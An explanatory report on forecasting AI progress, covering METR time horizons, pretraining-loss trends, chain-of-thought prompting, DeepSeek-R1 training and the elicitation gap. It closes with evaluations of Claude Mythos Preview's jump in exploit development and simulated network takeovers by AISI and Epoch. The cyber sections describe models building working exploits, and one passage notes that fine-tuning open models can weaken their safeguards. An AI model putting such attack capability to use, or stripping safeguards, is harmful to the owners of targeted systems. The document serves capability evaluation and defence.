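Someone could have forecast this fairly well from METR's original data. The best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. Kwa and colleagues had found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and closer to every four months since 2024. Over the 20 months to November 2026, the longer trend gives a horizon of about 7 hours and the recent one gives 32. The recent trend is much closer to the measured 27 hours, although METR changed the tasks in between. A forecaster who took the usual precaution of relying on the longer record would have been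 too low by a factor of almost four. Most forecasters whose predictions Todd checked were also too low. They expected the 80% horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, which it did in April. Todd had predicted 6 hours by the end of the year, and in October that looked about right.

A correct trend for one quantity can also give a badly wrong date for another. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, known as Bio Anchors, extrapolated the growth of computing power and estimated how much of it a human-level AI would need. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra was right about the growth of computing power and its importance, but the forecast's headline date, in the 2050s, was about twenty years too late.

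The time-horizon trend may not extend to work that is hard to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

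Companies' internal figures are lower too. *Research acceleration*, from OpenAI, estimates how often coding agents completed OpenAI researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. In October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

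These figures imply that the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own research work rose from a little under an hour to a little over two hours. That is slower growth than METR's trend, which would nearly quadruple a horizon in seven months, and the resulting horizon is less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. The comparison is rough because OpenAI estimated both the task lengths and whether the agents had succeeded. It still shows that a forecast can correctly predict METR's chart while misjudging how much work a company can hand over to AI.

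### A break in OpenAI's loss record

Pre-training loss had seemed a steadier guide to progress than any benchmark. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reported the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on code from its own codebase that the company had kept out of training. Log-perplexity, or average loss per token, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model that began solving open maths problems. These values correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

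Pretraining loss began falling much faster in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

A scaling law with fixed constants would lead a forecaster to expect the opposite. The formula that OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's loss, written here as *L* = *aC*<sup>−*b*</sup> + *c* with a positive *b*, gives

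yearly fall in loss = *b* × (*L* − *c*) × *g*

where *g* is the yearly growth of the logarithm of training compute *C*. As *L* gets closer to the floor *c*, the same growth in compute reduces it by less. For loss to fall 7.1 times as fast, *g* would have to rise at least 7.1 times. If OpenAI's training compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would now have to grow nearly 19,000-fold a year, which is impossible. If it had been growing by only half each year, an 18-fold yearly increase would be enough. OpenAI did not publish the compute behind each model, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the break came from compute.

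The old slope may have been unusually shallow. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automated research. Better research can change the constants *a* and *b*, so a law fitted to the old models no longer applies. The developer can refit the law on new small models, but an outside forecaster can see only that the old curve was wrong.

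Part of the break could be a measurement artefact. thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this possibility, and that OpenAI admits it held out only a small amount of data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o. If each new token covers more text, it is harder to predict, and progress between GPT-4 and later models would look smaller than it was. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the old slope would be too shallow and the sevenfold change exaggerated. The tokenizer change could not have caused the fall in 2026, two years later.

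Even a perfect forecast of loss would have missed much of what happened between 2023 and 2025. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply from Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that loss says nothing about the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives these figures from it, using Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index:

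| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores well below o1 and o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. The capability index therefore began rising faster in 2024, while OpenAI's loss barely moved, and the loss began falling faster in 2026.

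AI's growing role in its own development can change the rate of progress again. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the results of METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. Since October 2025, the company's capability index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

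### Forecasts of particular theorems

In autumn 2026, AI settled three famous questions in mathematics and theoretical computer science. On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that month in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate solutions is as hard as exactly solving some of the hardest puzzles in computing. On 26 October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. The hypothesis said that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, must grow exponentially with the problem's size. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the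 prime numbers are spread. thezvi notes in *AI #196* that Anthropic later used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

Few experts forecast results like these so soon. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, over 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI's AI solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%. He now calls that estimate "woefully off", although one result doesn't prove it was unreasonable, since events with a 7% chance happen about one time in 14. Todd says Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the progress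 in maths, which he did in July 2025.

These forecasts all concern classes of problems, and none includes a date for resolving the Unique Games Conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis or the Riemann hypothesis specifically. Some experts had estimated how likely particular conjectures were to be true. In *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* (2019), Ryan Williams gave the Exponential Time Hypothesis a 70% chance of being true and its stronger version 25%. Both hypotheses are false. Williams was right to doubt the stronger version, but such estimates don't predict when a proof will come or whether a machine will find it.

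A better forecast of benchmark scores might not have helped much. Todd underestimated FrontierMath scores, but also expected a larger gap than there turned out to be between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new mathematical ideas. Someone who correctly predicted 94% on FrontierMath would still have had to guess the size of that gap. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year, but it learned that a loss of about 0.76 was low enough for major results only when a model at that level started producing them.

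The same difficulty appears in much older benchmark records. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of someone looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013. They might have estimated the scores for 2015, but they could not have predicted from the chart that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016. A combined index can rise smoothly while the abilities in it improve at different times, because gains in one offset a pause in another. A forecaster can use the index's trend to estimate roughly how much improvement to expect, but not which abilities will improve.

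OpenAI's Pachocki expects the company's next models to show further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today. At the rate since February 2026, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with nearly three years at the earlier rate.

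## Abilities found after training, from step-by-step prompting to DeepSeek-R1

Developers can also overlook abilities in models they have already trained, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible prompts of 20 tokens. If a skill appears only after certain wordings, a model can have it for years before anyone tries one of those wordings.

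GPT-3 is the best-documented case of an ability found after training. OpenAI published the model in 2020, but researchers did not measure until 2022 how much better it did at arithmetic word problems when it wrote out its working.

### Step-by-step prompting

In ordinary few-shot prompting, the solved examples contain only questions and answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the reasoning steps that lead to each answer. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt first shows that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then had to answer a new question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. With the ordinary prompt, it answered 27. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote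 that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer.

Eight such examples raised the score of Google's largest PaLM model on GSM8K from 18% to 57%, with no further training. One likely reason is that a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and each step it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Wei and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations. Extra computation alone was not enough, because models that wrote a row of dots in place of the steps did about as well as with ordinary prompting. Putting the reasoning after the answer did not help either, which suggests that the steps do more than help the model retrieve relevant facts.

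The technique worked only in large models. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and often scored lower than without it. The 2022 survey of emergent abilities, also led by Jason Wei, reports that chain-of-thought prompting starts to help at about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A researcher who tried it only on a small model would have concluded that it did harm. But this threshold applies to prompting, not to all step-by-step work. The survey also lists an experiment in which fine-tuned models with only 40 million parameters benefited from writing out the steps of eight-digit additions.

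Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, did without the examples. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then used a second prompt to get the final answer. They tested the original GPT-3 models on MultiArith, a set of word problems that take several steps:

| Prompt | GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters |
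|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Eight solved examples, answers only | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 2.3% | 19.0% |
| Eight solved examples with working | 6.3% | 44.3% |

The worked examples might have taught the model something about the method, but "Let's think step by step" contains no information about arithmetic. Whatever the model needed to get those extra answers right must already have been in its parameters.

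Kojima and colleagues ran these tests in April and May 2022, about two years after OpenAI published GPT-3. Reynolds and McDonell had already tried the idea in 2021, using "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" on a simple problem, but did not measure its effect across tests. The best-known result from Kojima and colleagues, a rise from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, is weaker evidence about this delay because it comes from a newer model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

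Small changes in wording affected the score a lot. On that newer model, "Let's think" scored 57.5% and "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%. The step-by-step sentence also lowered the score on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 64.6%, so it does not improve performance on every task.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, so any ability it brings out was already there. It is much harder to tell whether an ability is new after reinforcement learning, which does change the parameters. Most of the debate has been about DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and described in *Nature* that September.

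Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only been through pre-training. They gave it no human-written solutions to imitate. Training repeated these steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a question in maths, programming or logic.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against a set of tests. A correct answer earns a reward. There is a further reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format.
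3. The algorithm scores each answer against the rest of its group, as (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, ignoring the reward for format. Each correct answer then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they are all average, so the model learns nothing from that question. It can still learn from rare successes, because even if it solves a problem only 1% of the time, about 15% of groups will contain at least one correct answer.

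The main test was AIME 2024, an American school math competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. During training, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each problem. The model's responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Both the score and the response length jumped at step 8,200 because the researchers had just doubled the maximum response length.

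Guo and colleagues also reported an "aha moment", when an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through an algebra problem, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. The model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often at around this stage of training. They took this as a sign that a model with the right incentives develops advanced problem-solving strategies on its own. They rewarded only the answer and its format, not self-correction, so the self-correction is emergent in the design sense.

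### Where the self-correction came from

Self-correction appeared before the reinforcement learning, however. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 competition problems and found that it wrote things like "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero corrected itself more often, but this was not clearly the source of its higher scores. The researchers sampled 100 R1-Zero answers to each question in a set, and on nearly half of the questions, the answers with self-correction were no more accurate than those without it.

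Liu and colleagues suspect that the growth in length was partly an artefact too. The training algorithm divides each answer's adjustment by its length, and in their account this teaches the model to make its wrong answers long. A wrong answer with a score of −0.58 is penalised by 0.00058 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but by only a tenth of that if it has 10,000. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without this division or a second scaling step, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy did not fall. This can't fully explain R1-Zero's longer answers, because the same division favours short answers among the correct ones, and R1-Zero's correct answers were still about eight times as long as the base model's. Some of that difference must come from R1-Zero solving harder problems, which take longer.

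*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tracked the word "wait" in 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from base models that hardly ever used it. Accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems rose by a median of 42.9 points. In 17 of the runs, "wait" stayed below one use per 20,000 tokens, and other phrases such as "hold on" did not replace it. One model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4% while it used the word four times in 2.4 million tokens, though an unsuitable prompt partly explained the low starting score.

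The word came from training data instead. Of 14 models that developers had fine-tuned on written-out reasoning, 13 began using it. In OLMo-3, whose developers released copies from every stage of training, the word was almost absent after the main pre-training and appeared in the next stage, when the data included such reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised its frequency from about 5 uses per 1,000 tokens to nearly 13.

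Kou and colleagues also tested whether the word meant anything by planting an arithmetic error in half-finished solutions. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 got better at telling flawed solutions from sound ones, but it also became more likely to report errors in solutions that had none.

None of this traces R1-Zero's own use of "wait" to particular documents. But Guo and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the base model was pre-trained on a large amount of reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero is therefore poor evidence that self-correction can arise from rewards alone. The improvement in its AIME score is a separate matter, since Kou and colleagues studied runs showing that accuracy can improve enormously without the word "wait".

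### Does reinforcement learning add new solutions?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model could not solve at all. They used pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

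1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easy one 30% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

| Attempts per problem | Base model, easy problem | Base model, hard problem | Base model, average | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 45% |
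| 10 | 97% | 18% | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 87% | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, and the base model is far better with a hundred.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning, mostly with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but their base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts. When the team trained a model themselves, its single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

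With so many attempts, a model could reach a correct answer by luck. Someone who picked AIME answers at random would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 problems that it got right less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of them at least one solution was valid throughout. The same was true of five of the six AIME problems they could judge. The same pattern appeared on programming benchmarks, where guessing almost never produces a program that passes every test.

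"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" (2025) concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, made models better at finding solutions they could already reach but added no new ones. Fine-tuning on another model's reasoning, by contrast, could extend what a model was able to solve. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given.

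What a base model has read seems to limit how much reinforcement learning can do for it. Liu and colleagues took a small Llama model, gave some copies extra pre-training, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to each. These are average scores on five maths tests:

| Extra pre-training | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| Maths text | 6.0% | 14.8% |
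| Maths text, then questions joined to their solutions | 0.1% | 20.7% |

Of the three copies, the one that scored lowest before reinforcement learning scored highest after it, so testing them beforehand would have been misleading about which was most promising.

Researchers still disagree about how far the conclusion of Yue and colleagues extends. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do if the training follows a curriculum, which usually runs from easier problems to harder ones. This could help with the groups of 16 wrong answers that teach a model nothing, because a model that has mastered easier problems may start to solve a few of the harder ones and learn from those successes. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the question as still debated and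 cites Venhoff and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models mainly learn when to use abilities that the base model already has. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training, or training in which a model acts and sees the results, would give a different answer.

For long tasks, the two sides may disagree less than they seem to. As with exact-match scores, the chances of getting each step right multiply. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the figure to 95%, it succeeds more than a third of the time. The base model would almost certainly fail every attempt in a test of a few hundred, so the ability would look new under pass@*k* even though training had only made each step more reliable.

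### What a failed test can rule out

A model that passes a test has the ability, but a failure shows only that the prompts, tools and number of attempts used in that test did not bring the ability out. The difference between what a test brings out and what better methods would bring out is often called the elicitation gap.

The choice of prompt can account for a model's entire score. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from Alibaba, on five maths tests with different prompts. It averaged 0.0% with the template that DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero, 23.8% with four solved examples, and 38.2% with the question alone. But on AIME, one of the five tests, it scored only 0.2% with the question alone and 16.7% with Alibaba's own template. A tester who used the best prompt overall would therefore have missed nearly everything the model could do on AIME.

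The number of attempts also matters. If a model succeeds at a task 0.5% of the time, a test of 100 attempts will probably miss it, but a user who makes 1,000 attempts is 99% likely to get at least one success. That success is useful only if the user can recognise it. A person with a thousand proposed recipes for a chemical and no laboratory can't tell which one is right, but it's possible to check automatically whether a program breaks into a computer.

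Tools can change what a model can do without changing the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an AI agent as a language model plus a "harness", the surrounding program that writes its prompts, calls tools such as a web browser and feeds back the results. Anyone can write a better harness after a company finishes its safety tests. Guo and colleagues noted that DeepSeek-R1 could not use search engines or calculators, and they expected tools to make such models much more capable. They also warned that outsiders can fine-tune a publicly available model in ways that weaken its safeguards. Under the lead-time argument, an ability found this way gives no warning time.

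A failed test is still some evidence that a model lacks an ability. Better prompting barely helped the smaller GPT-3 models, so some abilities are absent, or at least out of reach of the methods people have tried. The evidence is stronger when testers have put in more effort than any likely attacker would, using fine-tuning, good tools and many attempts.

The work of Yue and colleagues also suggests a way to get some warning. If reinforcement learning mostly makes rare successes common, a developer can sample a base model hundreds of times on a dangerous task before that training begins, and treat even one success as a sign that more may follow. This would miss abilities of the 20-step kind. It is also affordable only when each attempt is cheap, which was not the case for the simulated network attack that van Adrichem and colleagues priced.

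## Claude Mythos Preview and the jump in exploit development

In early 2026, Anthropic saw rare successes of this kind on a dangerous task. It gave Claude Opus 4.6, the best model it had released, several hundred attempts to take control of part of the Firefox web browser. The attempts cost about $4,000 in total, and the model succeeded twice. On 7 April, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had succeeded 181 times in a repeat of the experiment.

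Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" it to develop exploits, and that this ability had emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning.

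Anthropic offered the model only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software that it launched with Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and others (Anthropic, 2026). The aim was to let defenders fix their software before other models with similar skills became widely available. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company's safety framework did not require it to limit access.

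### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone could misuse, and an exploit is a working method of misusing it, for example to run an attacker's instructions on someone else's computer. An attacker needs both. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding vulnerabilities. In two weeks it found 22 in Firefox, and Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated 14 of them high-severity. But it could almost never turn a vulnerability into an exploit, and Anthropic estimated that exploiting one cost about ten times as much as finding one.

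Anthropic later turned the Firefox experiment into a standard test. A model makes five attempts to build an exploit from each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found. It gets full marks only if its exploit can read a secret and copy it to another folder, which ordinary web code cannot do.

The 181 successes are limited in scope. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws, and the test left out the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage when an attack gets through. Almost every success also relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic repeated the test without the crashes from those two, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Overall, it could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and unreliably.

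As with three-digit addition, a large jump in working exploits can come from a smaller improvement in the underlying skills, because an exploit works only if every step succeeds. If an exploit takes ten steps, raising the success rate for each step from 63% to 97% raises the rate for the whole exploit from about 1% to 74%.

Tests that give credit for partial progress support this explanation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it released in June, compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.8, a newer public model than Opus 4.6:

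| What the model has to do | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description (CyberGym) | 78.1% | 83.1% |
| Make a program crash, with no hints (OSS-Fuzz) | 61.5% | 76.7% |
| Progress towards an exploit, out of 16 stages (ExploitBench) | 5.56 | 9.90 |
| Build a complete exploit (Firefox) | 8.8% | 70.8% |

The two models are fairly close at triggering flaws but far apart at finishing exploits. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but rarely got further.

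Academic researchers published ExploitBench in May. It uses 41 flaws, since fixed, in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code, and leaves several of the usual defences switched on. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview gained full control on 21 of the 41. No other model they tested did so under the standard conditions. One other model on the public leaderboard did so twice, with the help of its own special software.

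A second new benchmark, ExploitGym, covers 898 fixed flaws, including some in the Linux operating system. With two hours per flaw and defences turned off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, although ExploitBench's developers checked the results and transcripts.

### Tests by the UK government

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, in which a model must break into a test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete any challenge at that level.

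AISI also built a simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Here too, the average number of steps showed a clear but moderate improvement, while complete takeovers went from zero to three.

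The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI later added a version of the network with basic protections, such as antivirus software on every machine. As of June, no model had completed that version, although the best had reached step 21 of 23.

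A later version of Mythos Preview did better, completing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, a test the earlier version had failed to complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 with the trend in time horizons, which AISI measures on security tasks at an 80% success rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. In a year, the horizon would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. The two models were well above both trends.

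AISI could not tell whether the two models marked a one-off break from the earlier trend or the start of a faster one. It also could not measure how far above the trend they were, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process.

### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. Epoch's indexes use item response theory, a method that researchers also use to analyse exams. It gives every model a capability *C* and every test a difficulty *D*, and chooses these numbers so that each model's score on each test comes out close to

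1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

where *a* describes how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model can have a place on the scale even if it has taken only some of the tests.

The formula also shows why people disagreed about Mythos Preview at first. Suppose that *a* is 1 and that two models are 3 and 5 units above a test's difficulty. They will score 95% and 99% on that test, but 27% and 73% on one that is 4 units harder. Early comparisons with GPT-5.5 relied on tests that both models had nearly mastered, and the difference became visible once harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared. Some of the early comparisons also used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was about as good as GPT-5.5.

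Since early 2025, the best scores on the index had risen in roughly a straight line. The version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing partners received was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The trend would have reached the same level in about November 2026, with a range of July 2026 to May 2027. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

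The index mostly measures how well a model builds exploits. Only one of the benchmarks is explicitly about defence, and much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from four that test exploit development or complete attacks. Epoch AI therefore treats the lead as evidence of a leap in exploit development and assesses flaw-finding separately.

### Whether it is better at finding flaws

The best models had nearly mastered every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code, so it looked instead at how many serious flaws 21 large organisations had recorded. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 flaws in Firefox 150, compared with the 22 that Opus 4.6 had found for an earlier release.

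These figures reflect both the model's skill and the amount of searching. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage to Project Glasswing, so companies had far more AI looking through their code, and the results of such searches depend heavily on volume. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, at a total cost of under $20,000. The single run that found a 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. With the same budget and code, Opus 4.6 might have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier when someone has already pointed to the right piece of code.

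Mythos Preview did less well on the software library curl, which its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. It found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. However, curl is one of the most heavily checked pieces of software in the world, so it may have had few flaws left for even a much better model to find.

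Mythos Preview seems better at judging which suspected flaws matter. If a model can build an exploit for a flaw, the flaw is real. Security contractors who reviewed 198 of its reports agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. This saves time for human reviewers, who were the bottleneck. When Anthropic announced the model, software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the possible flaws it had found.

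### By-product or training target

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) had already described Claude's hacking skills as a by-product, citing them as an example of "emergent abilities". Carlini and colleagues also explain Mythos Preview's skills as a by-product, and point out that the improvements that made it better at exploiting flaws also made it better at fixing them.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts this account and suspects that the jump came from reinforcement learning aimed at hacking. Millidge has no inside information and calls the argument highly speculative. Millidge thinks more pre-training brings broad but modest improvements, while a spike in one skill usually comes from reinforcement learning on that skill. Hacking is almost ideal for such training, because a program can easily check whether an attack worked and there is plenty of free software to practise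 on. Anthropic already had the equipment for training models on programming tasks, and it could have turned its safety tests for hacking into training exercises. Mythos Preview's scores also fit this explanation, since they rose enormously in hacking, substantially in programming and less in most other areas.

The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| | If the skill is a by-product | If Anthropic trained it directly |
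|---|---|---|
| Other skills | Hacking improves in step with coding and reasoning | Hacking improves far more than coding and reasoning |
| Other laboratories | They get the skill once their models are as good in general, even if they do not want it | They can get it with existing models by building the right exercises |
| Prevention | Hard without holding back coding ability | A developer can leave the exercises out |

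The uneven scores are weaker evidence for direct training than they look. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so exploit scores would rise faster than most others even if every skill had improved by the same amount. On CyberGym, which requires only a crash, the score rose from 67% for Opus 4.6 to 83% for Mythos Preview. The model's general ability also rose unusually fast. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's general capability index, improvement in the period leading up to Mythos Preview was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysts divided the two periods. Anthropic attributes this to unpublished advances by its human researchers. The by-product explanation depends on a broad improvement like this one, but such an improvement does not rule out extra training in security.

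For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025, a small team at Anthropic worked specifically on improving the model's ability to find flaws in code, fix them and test simulated systems for weaknesses. The team deliberately avoided advanced exploitation and writing malware. Anthropic has not said publicly whether it did similar work for Mythos Preview. If it did, the model could have practised the steps that come just before building exploits, even if nobody trained it to build them.

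Its system cards do not settle the question, because their descriptions of training do not list the reinforcement learning tasks. The Mythos Preview card mentions material from the internet, public and private datasets, text generated by other models, and "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two months later, uses almost the same words.

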